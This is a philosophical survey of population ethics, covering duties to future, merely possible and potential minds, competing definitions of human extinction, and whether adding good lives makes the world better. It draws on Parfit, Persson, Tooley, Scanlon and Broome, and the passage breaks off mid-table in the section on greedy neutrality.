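# Duties to possible future intelligences and the moral weight of human survival

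## Which future minds, and what counts as human survival

Do people alive now have duties to intelligent beings that do not exist yet and may never exist? This question belongs mainly to population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with acts affecting how many beings exist and which ones. It is hard to separate from the question of how much humanity's survival matters, because whether humans survive partly determines which other minds come to exist.

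Suppose a pandemic wipes out humans in the next few centuries but most other animals survive. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) cites models in which the biosphere, or at least its land plants, lasts another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. Some fifty million years from now, the descendants of today's raccoons might talk, keep records and build cities. That would probably not happen if humans survived. According to Gizmodo, humans already occupy the niche that would produce a human-like intelligence, and a new intelligent species would need at least hundreds of thousands of years to evolve, more likely millions. Mills and colleagues raise the possibility that human-like intelligence has already evolved several times among our close relatives, and that our own ancestors "pulled up the ladder" by dominating the niche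 and driving the others to extinction.

The raccoon civilisation is only a possibility. Natural selection increases intelligence only where it helps animals survive and breed, according to an article in The Conversation on life some fifty million years after humans. The philosopher Toby Ord told Big Think that the chance of something like us evolving again is much smaller than people imagine. But even the possibility raises two questions. If we survive for a billion years and the raccoon civilisation therefore never arises, have we done wrong, and to whom? If we die out and it does arise, is our end any less bad?

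### Minds that do not exist yet

A *future mind* does not exist yet but will. The first baby born in 2100 is one, assuming people are still having babies. A *merely possible mind* could have existed but never does, like the child two people would have had if they had met. A *potential mind* is an existing thing that could develop into a mind of a certain kind, such as an embryo or an animal lineage like the raccoon's. The city-builders are future minds if humans die out and evolution produces them, and merely possible minds if humans survive. Much of the subject's difficulty arises because which label fits them depends partly on what we do.

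Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, gives the usual account of *moral status*, on which something has moral status if it or its interests matter morally in their own right. Many philosophers tie moral status to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Others think that consciousness without such feelings is enough, or that preferences are enough even without consciousness. A minority extend moral status to living things with no mental life at all. The choice among these views makes a great difference to whether a machine would have moral status, but little to whether a future species of mammal would.

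Moral reasons also differ in who, if anyone, could complain if we ignored them. A *directed duty* is one we owe to a particular being, whom we wrong if we break it. For example, a borrower owes it to the lender to pay the money back. An *impersonal reason* is a reason to make the world better that doesn't depend on owing this to anyone in particular. Suppose a couple decide against having another child, who would have been happy. No child exists to complain. If the couple had a moral reason to have the child, apart from what the child would have meant to the family, it was that the world would have been better with that life in it.

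An *axiology*, a theory of which outcomes are better than others, does not by itself settle what anyone must do. Mogensen assumes only that it has some bearing on our duties. A person can consistently think that the extra child would make the world better and that the couple were entirely free to say no.

*Prevention*, which means acting so that a later intelligence never arises, also differs from killing or harming one that exists. If a civilisation settles a planet of microbes where intelligent life would have evolved a billion years later, there is no victim anyone could point to at the time, as there would be if it had bombed its neighbours.

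Later minds could come from four sources, and our survival affects each differently. Our own descendants will exist only if we last long enough to have them. A new intelligent species on Earth would probably arise only if we were gone. A civilisation around another star could arise whether or not we survive, unless we reach that star first, which we might on astronomical timescales. Mills and colleagues estimate that crossing the Milky Way would take roughly 100 million years even in slow ships, while the galaxy is about ten billion years old. Artificial minds will exist only if somebody builds them. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that leading theories in the philosophy of mind allow for consciousness on digital hardware, and they find it plausible that such beings would matter morally at least about as much as humans.

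These categories can overlap. For example, a mind that began as a scan of a human brain is a descendant of humans that runs on artificial hardware. A *successor* is an intelligence of any origin that comes to occupy the place humans hold, or would have held.

### What "human" can mean

In its plainest sense, human extinction is the death of the last *Homo sapiens*. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, compares it to the death of the last dodo. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a catastrophe could kill billions without causing extinction in this sense, if anyone survived. Even a surviving population that can no longer breed is not yet extinct.

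Finneron-Burns doubts that the mere survival of *Homo sapiens* is what people who worry about extinction have in mind, and gives three test cases. In one, a catastrophe leaves one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but will never rebuild a population. In another, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason, along with complex language, art and science. In a third, every human alive leads a wretched life, perhaps under a worldwide tyranny. The species survives in all three, but it is hard to believe that anyone campaigning to save humanity would be satisfied.

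The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean "Earth-originating intelligent life", whatever its species. He sees no reason to think that the biological species is what we have reason to value. In his view, if our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with people like us, that need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable. Greaves and MacAskill keep the tie to ancestry, using "human" for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if those descendants belong to another species or are not biological.

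Suppose that humans build conscious machines, have fewer and fewer children, and finally die out, while the machines carry on with science, music and friendship. This is human extinction in the species sense. It is not extinction in Bostrom's sense, because intelligent life from Earth continues, or in Greaves and MacAskill's, provided that the machines count as our descendants and matter morally about as much as we do. One person could therefore try to stop this event and another try to bring it about, though both say they want to prevent human extinction.

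On Finneron-Burns's definition, humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so she would count replacement by machines as extinction, however well the machines lived. She concedes that anyone who gives human bodies this role has to explain why they matter. She suggests that it matters *to us* that our own kind reasons, has a culture and flourishes, even if it makes no difference from a cosmic point of view.

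The definitions come apart in other cases too:

| Event | Death of the last *Homo sapiens* | Bostrom | Greaves and MacAskill | Finneron-Burns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people survive and cannot rebuild a population | Not extinct | Not extinct | Not extinct | Extinct |
| Conscious machines of comparable moral status, descended from us, replace us | Extinct | Not extinct | Not extinct | Extinct |
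| Intelligent machines with no moral status replace us | Extinct | Depends on whether machines count as "life" | Extinct | Extinct |
| We leave no descendants, and a new species builds a civilisation much later | Extinct | Extinct, then begun again | Extinct | Extinct |

Bostrom's wording fits the last row awkwardly. Intelligent raccoons would originate on Earth, so his wording, taken literally, implies that humanity would end and then resume fifty million years later.

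The definition of humanity that people find natural tends to depend on what they value. Mogensen observes that someone who wants to conserve existing things of value will look for likeness to present people in mind and body, and will not count radically alien descendants as part of humanity. Someone who cares about the values that govern the future may accept very strange descendants, as long as they became strange for good reasons. The choice of definition seldom matters for near-term catastrophes, since the end of *Homo sapiens* in the next few decades would usually be the end of humanity under any definition. Machine successors are the most likely exception, because they would not need time to evolve.

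### Going extinct and being extinct

The philosopher Émile P. Torres distinguishes two meanings of "extinction". *Going extinct* is the process by which humans disappear, including any pain and early death it involves. *Being extinct* is the state afterwards, in which no humans exist. The distinction resembles the one between dying and being dead, and a person may dread one but be indifferent to the other. Almost everyone agrees that going extinct would be terrible if it meant billions of violent deaths. People disagree about what moral difference being extinct makes, and Torres sorts their answers into three groups.

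On *equivalence views*, human extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about. These views imply that if everyone freely chose to have no children, and nobody suffered or died early as a result, nothing bad would have happened. Torres holds a qualified version of this view.

On *further-loss views*, our absence is bad too, because of what it rules out. Supporters of the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, see the loss as all the happy lives that nobody will live. Others point to the loss of art and science, or of projects that take many generations to finish. On these views, even a gentle extinction in which people stop having children would be a loss.

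On *pro-extinctionist views*, it would be better for humanity to be extinct than to continue, usually because of the suffering in human lives or the harm humans do to other animals. Hardly anyone who holds such a view wants people killed. David Benatar, the best-known living defender, accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children. Someone can also think an empty world would be better than ours without thinking it would be good.

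Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the comparison that divides these camps most clearly. Parfit asked readers to consider peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone, and to decide whether the difference is greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. With eight billion people alive, the smaller war would kill 7.92 billion, and the larger would kill another 80 million. Equivalence theorists who count deaths will find the first difference far greater, because it involves 99 times as many deaths. Parfit thought the second difference much greater, because 80 million survivors could rebuild and have descendants, and extinction would prevent that future. A year earlier, the astronomer Carl Sagan had estimated that about 500 trillion people were still to come if humanity lasted another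 ten million years at a steady population, with lifetimes of a hundred years. A pro-extinctionist can agree that each of the last 80 million deaths is a tragedy and still think a world without humans better than one in which the survivors start again.

Parfit's verdict depends on two assumptions. The first is that the survivors recover. If they are more like the last man and woman in Finneron-Burns's test case, their deaths would prevent little future life. The second is that nothing takes our place. If a raccoon civilisation arose and its members lived well, someone who values good lives wherever they occur would lose less than the comparison suggests, though someone who values specifically human art and company would lose just as much.

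Measuring the loss also requires choosing the right alternative for comparison. If a virus kills everyone in 2150, the nearest alternative history may be one where the same virus kills everyone in 2151, and by that comparison almost nothing was lost. Mogensen avoids this result by borrowing from Jeff McMahan's work on the harm of death. When a bus kills a young woman who stepped off the kerb without looking, we compare her death with the life she would have had without the accident, not with one in which the bus maimed her and she died a few weeks later. Similarly, the fair comparison for extinction is with a history in which the virus never appeared but which otherwise resembles ours as closely as possible.

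### Welfare levels and the zero point

Arguments about adding lives to the world usually give each life a single number for how well it goes, as a whole, for the one who lives it. Zero is the level at which good and bad balance. A life above zero is *worth living* and a life below zero is not, though this judges how the life goes, not the worth of whoever lives it. A very good life might be 5, a life only just worth living 1, and a life of near-constant torment −5. Philosophers have tried several times to define the zero level rigorously, and placing it is even harder for minds unlike ours. Speculation about very alien minds easily becomes confused, so Mogensen reasons mainly from existing animals.

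A mind that never exists has no welfare level, which is different from having a welfare level of zero. Somebody at zero still lives a life, with pleasures and pains. Mogensen's examples use a separate symbol for a mind that never exists. Imagine that one world contains only Ana, whose welfare is 5, while another contains Ana at 5 and Ben at 1. Total welfare is 5 in the first world and 6 in the second, so on the total view adding Ben makes the world better. Ana's life is the same in both. It is much less clear whether existing is better *for Ben*, because if he never existed, he would have no welfare level to compare with 1.

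## Whether a duty can be owed to a mind that may never exist

If Ben never exists, it is hard to see how anyone could have let him down. But the children of 2150 do not exist now either, and most people think we owe them something. Earl (2011), in *Ontology and the Paradox of Future Generations*, sets out the difficulty as three claims:

1. We have duties to future generations.
2. Future generations do not exist.
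3. We can have a duty to someone only if that someone exists.

Each claim looks true on its own, but they cannot all be true. Earl builds a second version by replacing duties with rights, and treats the two versions separately because we might have duties to something that has no rights, such as the natural environment.

### Giving up one of the three

Earl gives up the first claim and concludes that we have no duties to future generations. Earl admits that this is counterintuitive, because it seems to permit us to act in ways that will harm people in the distant future. Even if we owe the people of 2150 nothing, the world will be worse if they are ill and hungry, and that impersonal reason may be enough to rule out poisoning their water. Project Syndicate's *The Myth of Inter-generational Justice* similarly argues that unborn people have no rights, because they do not have anything, but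 that morality still limits what we may do to their interests.

Anyone who gives up the second claim has to explain how people not yet conceived can exist. One attempt relies on eternalism, the view that past, present and future are equally real. On that view, the people of 2150 are as real as we are but live later, much as people in Peru live elsewhere. Earl replies that this changes the meaning of "exist", which in the second claim means "exist now". In that sense, the father of a five-year-old cannot truthfully say that his eighty-year-old daughter exists, even if eternalism is true and she will live to be eighty.

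This reply makes the third claim harder to believe. If "exist" means "exist now", the third claim implies that we can have duties only to beings who exist now. Suppose an engineer knowingly pours weak concrete into a dam that will stand for 150 years and then give way. The people who drown in the valley have as good a complaint as anyone could have, and it is hard to see why being born after the dam was built should weaken it. Eklund (2020) doubts the third claim for a different reason, arguing that talk of existence is less clear than the claim assumes.

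The simplest way to give up the third claim is to say that a duty and the matching right can exist at different times. The engineer has the duty now. The people in the valley acquire the right when they come to exist, and the engineer's act violates it then.

### Persons we have reason to expect

Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, objects that this account is mistaken about when the wrong occurs. Suppose we can spend public money either on averting the worst of climate change or on trivial comforts for ourselves, and we choose the comforts. Our choice threatens people who will live two thousand years from now, but a generation living a century from now repairs the climate, and the distant people come to no harm. Floris holds that we still wronged them when we chose, because we ignored their claims. If they have no rights until they exist, we did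 not wrong them when we chose, and whether we ever wrong them depends on later events.

Floris therefore argues that people in the distant future have moral status today because they are *expected persons*, persons who are sufficiently likely to exist. We can respect a dead woman's wishes because they were hers, although she no longer exists. Similarly, Floris argues, we can let the value of people who will probably exist limit what we do now.

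On this account, distant people have a lower status at present than living people do. Floris argues that if one thing is valuable only for the sake of another, the second is more valuable. Being an expected person matters only because being a person does, just as a chance to bring schooling to a poor district matters only because the schooling would. The living therefore come first when the interests at stake are equally weighty, so if the climate money could instead meet an equally weighty need of people who are chronically undernourished, we should feed them. A grave harm to distant people still outweighs a trivial comfort for us. Once distant people are alive, they will have the same status we have today.

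The step about derived value is doubtful, because a banker's draft is valuable only for the money it can be exchanged for, yet it may be worth exactly as much. Someone could also agree that choosing the comforts was wrong and still doubt that it wronged people who came to no harm. A man who drives drunk down an empty road, for example, acts badly but has no victim.

Whether we can owe a duty to a possible mind depends largely on how probable its existence must be. Humans two thousand years from now may be probable enough. The raccoon civilisation probably is not, if Ord is right that anything like us is unlikely to evolve again. If we wrong the people we expect to live in two thousand years, and an asteroid kills everyone in 2500, we will have wronged people who never exist. Floris accepts this kind of result because whether we acted well should not depend on events beyond our control.

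It is less clear what to say when our own decision is the reason possible minds never exist. They may be quite likely to exist before we decide, but nobody expects them once we have decided against them. Grey (1996), in *Possible Persons and the Problems of Posterity*, defends the common beliefs that future people have a right to a decent environment and that they have no right to be born. A duty that depends on someone existing can be very demanding and still give us no reason to bring that person into existence.

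### Can non-existence be worse for someone?

A directed duty to create someone would make more sense if never existing could be bad for that being. In *Inclusive Ethics* (2017), the philosopher Ingmar Persson argued that never existing is worse for a possible being than a good life, based on two premises that Persson called incontestable. The first is that nothing is good or bad for a being who has never existed. The second is that if nothing is good or bad for a being, that is worse for it than having a life that is good overall.

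Bykvist and Campbell, in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons* (2020), find two faults in this before they reach its substance. The second premise compares two facts that cannot both be facts, since a being for whom nothing is good cannot also have a life that is good for it overall. The conclusion also concerns something the premises never mention. They compare facts about what is good or bad for a being, whereas never existing is not itself a fact about good or bad. Bykvist and Campbell therefore rebuild the argument so that the conclusion does follow:

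1. For a merely possible being, non-existence is neither good nor bad overall.
2. Anything that is neither good nor bad overall for a being is worse for it than something that is good for it overall.
3. So for a merely possible being, non-existence is worse than a life that is good for it overall.

The second premise does not distinguish between having neutral value and having no value of any kind. Water at zero degrees Celsius has a temperature that is neither positive nor negative, and it is colder than water at five degrees. The number seven has no positive or negative temperature either, but only because it has no temperature, so it is not colder than anything. A dull afternoon may have neutral value for Ana, but it does not follow that non-existence has neutral value for Ben. If he never lives, he has no welfare level, so non-existence may have no value of any kind for him.

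The first premise requires that there *are* merely possible beings. Persson derives this from the truth that some beings may begin to exist in the future. Bykvist and Campbell reply that it is possible for the pope to have two children, but this does not mean there are, in any sense, two possible children of the pope. Persson's inference would be justified by the Barcan formula, a principle of modal logic which states that if there could be something of a certain kind, then there is something that could be of that kind. But the formula is highly controversial, and Persson told them that it was not what he had in mind.

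Even if there are merely possible beings, it matters whether one of them would have been the person in question. Bykvist and Campbell imagine Tommy, a child with a painful condition whose whole life is miserable. Suppose Tommy had never existed. If some merely possible being would have been Tommy, then a thing with no body, no location and no power to affect anything could have been a boy in a hospital bed, which is hard to believe. If none would have been Tommy, then whatever non-existence is like for such a being, we learn nothing from it about whether non-existence would have been better for Tommy. Persson seems to accept the second option and compares merely possible beings to properties, which concrete individuals "actualise". But it is odd to think that things could go well or badly for a property.

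Persson also offers an analogy with an anencephalic infant, one born without the parts of the brain that make consciousness possible. Nothing is good or bad for such an infant, yet its condition seems worse for it than a conscious, happy life would be. By analogy, never existing could be worse for a possible being than having a happy life. One reply is that the infant, unlike a merely possible being, is a living animal. It is also uncertain whether the infant itself is worse off. If each of us is essentially a being with the capacity for consciousness, giving the infant a working brain would create someone new, whom Bykvist and Campbell call Beth, and the infant would gain nothing from Beth's good life.

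These objections defeat Persson's argument without showing that its conclusion is false. In *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, Spencer defends the related view that a world where someone is happy is better for that person than a world where they never exist. A living woman can prefer a history in which she was never born, even though she would have had no preferences in it, and Spencer thinks her interests can work the same way. But these comparisons hold only in worlds where the person exists, so if someone is never born, that is not worse for them than a happy life would have been.

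Bykvist and Campbell think we can do without the comparison. A life can be *good* for the person who lives it whether or not it is *better* for them than nothing. Persson had argued that a reason to create someone based on this would disappear if we ignored it, because the person would never exist and we would have neglected nobody who counts. Bykvist and Campbell reply that the reason need not depend on who actually exists. It is enough that somebody would exist with a good life if we acted. On this view, we have a reason to create people, but we wrong nobody if we ignore it.

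### Counting only actual people

The logician W. V. Quine held that the interests of people not yet born matter, but only if those people will exist. He had separate reasons, drawn from his views about what exists, for refusing to recognise possibilities that never become actual. The restriction is attractive because it protects the people of 2150 without requiring us to be concerned for the countless people who could have existed but never will.

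But who will exist often depends on what we do, so under the restriction to actual people, whether an act is permissible can depend on whether we do it. Philosophers call this *normative variance*. Spencer describes a choice about whether to create Misery, a person whose life would be wretched and who would affect nobody else. If we create her, she is actual, so her suffering counts and we have done wrong. If we do not create her, her interests do not count, so creating her would have been permissible.

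The problem gets worse if we must create either Misery or Moremisery, whose life would be even more wretched. If only the person we create counts, then once we create Misery, we ought to have created Moremisery instead, because that would have been better for Misery. Spencer calls this conclusion clearly false.

In *Voices from another world*, Hare (2007) rejects all views on which whether an act is right depends only on its effects on actual people. Under *strong actualism*, we judge every option by its effects on the people who exist given what we in fact choose, so creating Misery is permissible as long as nobody does it. Under *weak actualism*, we judge each option by its effects on the people who would exist if we took that option. Creating Misery is then wrong whatever we do, but the view violates compelling principles about how obligation and permission are related. Hare also considers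 concern for people under a description. A woman may care about the health of *her child*, whichever child that turns out to be, and this concern can guide her before any particular child exists.

Spencer's own repair keeps strong actualism but removes any permission that would disappear if we acted on it, so creating Misery is wrong whether or not we do it. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025) argue in *The Parent Trap* that theories on which an act's rightness depends on the choice made still cannot explain the procreation asymmetry, one of the main things they are meant to explain.

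### A cost to the people who do count

Someone might accept normative variance in order to ignore people who never exist. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, tries to show that ignoring them can leave actual people worse off too. Gustafsson presents the case only in numbers, which would fit a family like this one. A couple have a daughter, Alice, and can stop there or have a son, Bob. If they have Bob, they will later have to choose which child to favour.

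| What the parents do | Alice's welfare | Bob's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Have no second child | 3 | Never exists |
| Have Bob, then favour Bob | 2 | 5 |
| Have Bob, then favour Alice | 4 | 1 |

The parents will not have a second child. They also know that if they had one, Bob, they would favour him, and they cannot commit now to doing otherwise. Suppose they want to maximise the total welfare of actual people only.

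If the parents reach the later choice, Bob exists and both children count. Favouring Bob gives a total of 7 and favouring Alice a total of 5, so the parents ought to favour Bob. In the first choice, only Alice counts, because Bob will never exist. She gets 3 without a brother and would get 2 with one, because her parents would favour him. So they ought not to have a second child.

The parents thus follow the restriction at each point. But if they had done the opposite both times, by having Bob and then favouring Alice, Alice would have had 4 instead of 3. Following the restriction has left the only person who counts worse off than she could have been.

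It may seem unfair to hold the 4 against them, because in that outcome Bob would exist and his interests would count too. Gustafsson replies that Bob does not in fact exist, so his interests are irrelevant by the restriction's own standard. A second case avoids this objection. Alice gets 2 if the parents stop at the first choice. If they go on, they can either create Bob, with 1 for Alice and 7 for Bob, or leave Alice as the only child with 3. They know that if they went on they would create Bob, so they stop and Alice gets 2, even though they could have reached an outcome with the same population in which she got 3. The result is the same whether they go by total or average welfare.

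The parents cannot always escape the problem by choosing the best plan open to them and ignoring the prediction that they will abandon it. In the first case, the best plan for Alice is to have Bob and then favour her, so they ought to have Bob. But once Bob exists, his interests count, and they ought to favour him. If they do what they ought to both times, Alice ends up with 2, which is worse than if they had stopped at one child. The approach works in the second case, but Gustafsson constructs a third, with three successive choices, where it fails for both total and average welfare.

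The problem arises because who counts changes from one choice to the next. On the ordinary total view, Bob's possible welfare counts from the start, so the parents ought to have him and favour him. This would leave Alice badly off but benefit Bob.

### What a kitten could become

Potential minds raise a different problem, because something already exists to which we might owe a duty. An embryo, unlike Bob, is something we can point to.

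Some opponents of abortion argue that an embryo has a right to life because of what it will become. Tooley, in *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972), calls the underlying idea the *potentiality principle*. Suppose some property, perhaps self-awareness, gives adult humans a right to life. Under the principle, any organism that will acquire that property in the normal course of its development already has a right to life.

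Tooley's case against it begins with an imaginary chemical. When someone injects it into a kitten's brain, the kitten grows into a cat with the mental powers of an adult human, able to think and to use language. Tooley argues as follows:

- Such a cat, once grown, has as much right to life as we do.
- Before anyone injects the kitten, it is not seriously wrong to withhold the chemical and kill the kitten instead. Inventing the drug does not give every newborn kitten a right to life.
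- If it is not seriously wrong to refrain from starting the change, it is not seriously wrong to stop it before the kitten has acquired the powers that matter. So if someone injects a kitten by accident, we may give it a neutralising drug, or kill it.
- The injected kitten has the same potential as a human embryo, except that it acquired it later, and the timing is morally irrelevant. So potential alone cannot make it seriously wrong to kill the embryo.

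Tooley thought the argument also applied to newborn babies, because he believed they do not yet have the concept of a continuing self.

The third step depends on what Tooley calls the *moral symmetry principle*. It applies to a process that normally leads to some outcome, where only the outcome matters morally. If stopping the process takes very little effort, and neither starting nor stopping it has any other effects, then intentionally stopping it is morally no different from intentionally not starting it, given the same motives. Tooley supports this with an example in which Jones wants Smith dead. In one version, Jones shoots Smith. In another, Jones sees that a bomb is about to kill Smith, is pleased to be spared the trouble, and says nothing. Tooley sees no significant difference between the two. Tooley thinks killing usually seems worse than letting die because killers usually have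 worse motives and saving people usually takes effort.

In Philip Devine's counterexample, a soldier repeatedly holds a child's head under water to make a captive reveal military secrets. The captive could stop this by talking but stays silent. Both act out of patriotism, yet the soldier seems to act far worse. Tooley answers that the principle applies to failing to interrupt a process but not to failing to stop another person's act. Helen Frowe finds this exception hard to believe. If Smith shoves a pram so that it rolls down a hill towards a lake, and Jones could catch it, Jones ought to. Jones has the same duty if the ground is flat and Smith has to push the pram all the way. If Frowe is right, Tooley cannot dismiss the torture case.

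The counterexample does not apply directly to the kitten case, where nobody is tortured, but another of Frowe's points does. Killing people leaves them worse off than if we had never been there, whereas failing to save them does not. Similarly, if we withhold the drug, the kitten grows up as it would have without us, but if we kill a kitten that has had the drug, it loses a future it was already going to have. Someone who thinks this difference matters can accept the second step of Tooley's argument and reject the third.

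That weakens Tooley's refutation but gives no reason to believe the potentiality principle. Something can have the potential to acquire a right without having it yet. Earl, then under forty, was potentially a septuagenarian but could not claim the one per cent sales-tax discount that Earl's home state gave senior citizens.

The raccoon lineage has an even weaker claim than the kitten, because the potentiality principle concerns an organism that will itself acquire the relevant powers. No raccoon alive today will acquire them, though its remote descendants might. Still, Tooley's argument is about a right to life, which Tooley distinguishes from the *value* of what a thing may develop into. Someone could accept the whole kitten argument and still think a lineage is worth preserving because it might one day produce philosophers.

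### What nobody could reasonably reject

In T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles for living together that nobody could reasonably reject. To reject a principle, a person needs a complaint about how it would affect them. For example, villagers who will drown when a dam fails could reject a principle that lets engineers build it with weak concrete. They could do so even if they are not yet born when the dam is built, because they will exist.

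In 2017 Finneron-Burns applied this test to human extinction. She considered four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or death to people alive at the time, and cause psychological trauma. She concluded that only the last two count under contractualism. People who never exist cannot reject anything. The end of civilisation may be a great loss, but it gives someone a personal complaint only if it damages their life.

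A plague that someone releases to kill everyone is therefore wrong for the same reasons as any mass killing, and the billions who would otherwise have been born do not make it more wrong. A gentle extinction through childlessness would wrong no one if nobody suffered as a result, but that condition is hard to meet. The last people alive would grow old with no one younger to look after them, and might find it hard to care about work that nobody would inherit. A contractualist can count these harms because they happen to people who exist.

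Scanlon meant contractualism to cover only what we owe to each other, which leaves room for other moral reasons. Someone can accept Finneron-Burns's conclusion and still think that the painless disappearance of humanity would be a disaster, although it would wrong nobody.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reject the conclusion. They object that Finneron-Burns and the philosopher Johann Frick, who reaches a similar result, both assume that non-existence cannot harm merely possible people and that such people therefore have no claim to be brought into existence. In their view, neither theory requires this. If they are right, a contractualist could recognise an "existential" claim. It would be a strange claim, because anyone whose claim we refused would never exist to press it. It would also need limits, because every couple who stop at two children would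 be refusing a third child's claim. And because contractualists usually weigh complaints against each other individually instead of adding them up, even trillions of such claims would not automatically outweigh the objection of one living woman who does not want to be pregnant.

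## Whether adding a good life makes the world better

Even if a gentle extinction would wrong nobody, it might still make the world worse, because it would prevent all the good lives that people would otherwise have lived. That depends partly on whether adding one person with a good life, without making anyone else worse off, makes the world better.

Many people feel that adding a good life does not in itself make the world better. In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, shares this intuition and shows how much of ordinary policy depends on it. When a government makes roads safer, the people it saves have children, who have children in turn. Over time, the welfare of these descendants will far exceed the welfare gained by the people saved. Yet Broome knew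 of no economist who had counted the descendants' welfare when valuing road safety.

Crowding doesn't explain this. Newcomers use up resources that others need, but so do people pulled alive from car wrecks, and nobody thinks we should leave them there. We also don't seem to treat the new life as a good that other considerations outweigh. Broome elsewhere considers a couple who stay childless because a child would be slightly bad for them. Most of us think they had no reason to have the child, so a slight disadvantage to themselves was enough to justify not having one.

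### The asymmetry

Hardly anyone is neutral about creating misery. If a couple know that any child they conceive will live for a few years in agony, they have a strong reason not to conceive one. McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, gave the name "the Asymmetry" to the view that if a life would be worse than no life at all, that is a strong moral reason not to create it, but if a life would be worth living, that is no reason to create it, or only a relatively weak one.

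McMahan's version concerns reasons for action. To compare a future with humans to a future without them, we need a version about outcomes. The one Mogensen uses makes two claims:

- Other things equal, adding lives that are not worth living makes an outcome worse.
- Other things equal, adding lives that are worth living makes an outcome neither better nor worse.

The second claim is the principle of neutrality. "Other things equal" means the new lives do not affect anyone else. Some people would limit the principle, because they think adding an extraordinarily good life improves the world. Broome therefore speaks of a *neutral range* of welfare levels, which may or may not have an upper end.

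### An argument for letting humanity end

The philosopher Nils Holtug argued in 2004 that anyone who accepts the asymmetry should welcome human extinction. His argument concerns the last few people on Earth, who would be equally content with or without children. They can repopulate the world or let humanity end. If they repopulate it, a few of their billions of descendants will surely be miserable. Under the asymmetry, this misery counts against creating those descendants, but the happiness of the others doesn't count in favor of creating them. So it would be better to let humanity end. Holtug considered this an objection to the asymmetry and, as Knutsson reports, called it the Problem of Extinction.

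R. I. Sikora had made much the same argument in 1978. He thought it absurd that adding a large group of people to the world should always be wrong in itself, and concluded that happy lives must have positive value. McMahan replied that in practice other things are seldom equal. People want children, for example, and this may be enough to offset the few bad lives. But he admitted that the argument still posed a challenge where existing people gain nothing, and he offered a version that needs only one child. Every child will suffer some pain. Unless its happiness can count against that pain, it is wrong, other things equal, to have any child. But if it can, it is hard to see why the happiness should not also count in favour of having the child.

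Mogensen thinks Holtug's argument fails because it relies on the hidden premise that a bad thing plus a neutral thing must be bad overall. Frick (2017) discusses the same premise in *On the survival of humanity* and calls it the *decomposition principle*. Simple arithmetic supports the premise (minus three plus zero is minus three) only if "neutral" means "worth zero", and Broome showed that it cannot mean that.

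### Why "neutral" cannot mean "exactly as good"

Mogensen presents the reasoning with very small populations. Consider three worlds that Ana and Ben might inhabit:

| World | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ana alone | 5 | Never exists |
| Ben added at 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ben added at 6 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose that adding a life worth living leaves the world exactly as good as before. Then the world with Ben at 5 and the world with Ben at 6 are each exactly as good as the world with Ana alone, so they are exactly as good as each other. But the world with Ben at 6 is better, because Ben is better off and Ana is no worse off.

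Defenders of neutrality therefore need a looser relation than being equally good. Broome borrows an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between looking after his mother in occupied France and leaving to join the Free French. Plausibly, neither choice was better and the two were not equally good, because the values at stake were too different to weigh precisely. Philosophers call such options *incommensurate*. If the world with Ana alone is incommensurate with each of the other two, nothing follows about how those two compare, so we can say that Ben is better off with 6.

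### How an added life can cancel a loss

This repair has a strange consequence. Suppose Ana must give something up if Ben is to have a reasonably good life:

| World | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ana alone | 5 | Never exists |
| Ben added with little | 5 | 1 |
| Ben added, equal shares | 4 | 4 |

The world with equal shares is better than the one where Ben has little, because it has the same two people, no inequality, and a total welfare of 8 instead of 6. By the principle of neutrality, the world where Ben has little is not worse than the world with Ana alone, so the world with equal shares is not worse than the world with Ana alone either. If it were, the world where Ben has little would also be worse than the world with Ana alone, because it is worse than the world with equal shares.

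Between the first row and the last, Ana loses one unit of welfare, which is bad, and Ben is added, which is supposed to be neutral. Yet the last row is not worse than the first. In Broome's version, a man dies at sixty instead of eighty, and adding a woman with a moderately good life is enough to stop the outcome from being worse. Broome calls this kind of neutrality *greedy* because it neutralises bad things.

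So anyone who accepts the asymmetry, and who also thinks that equal shares improve on the unequal world, has to reject the decomposition principle. But Holtug's argument needs that principle. Mogensen, adapting work by Tomi Francis, also gives a case that answers Holtug more directly. It adds a third person, here called Carla:

| World | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana alone | 5 | Never exists | Never exists |
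| Two lives barely worth living added | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One bad and one good life added | 5 | −1 | 5 |

The last world seems better than the middle one, since Ben loses two units and Carla gains four. By neutrality, the middle world is not worse than the world with Ana alone. So the last world, even though it contains a life not worth living, is also not worse than the world with Ana alone. If this is right, a few miserable descendants need not make it worse for humanity to continue.

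Someone could object to the step from the middle world to the last because it pushes Ben below zero for Carla's benefit. People drawn to the asymmetry may be especially reluctant to let one person's happiness make up for another's misery. Mogensen claims only that the step is plausible and that the asymmetry does not rule it out. That is enough to show that the asymmetry does not by itself favour extinction, but not that everyone who accepts it can avoid Holtug's conclusion.

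### How an added life can cancel a gain

So far, greedy neutrality has helped people who accept the asymmetry and want humanity to survive. It also causes them trouble, because it can cancel good things as well as bad ones:

| World | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ana alone | 5 | Never exists |
| Ana gains, Ben added with little | 6 | 1 |
| Ana as before, Ben added with plenty | 5 | 5 |

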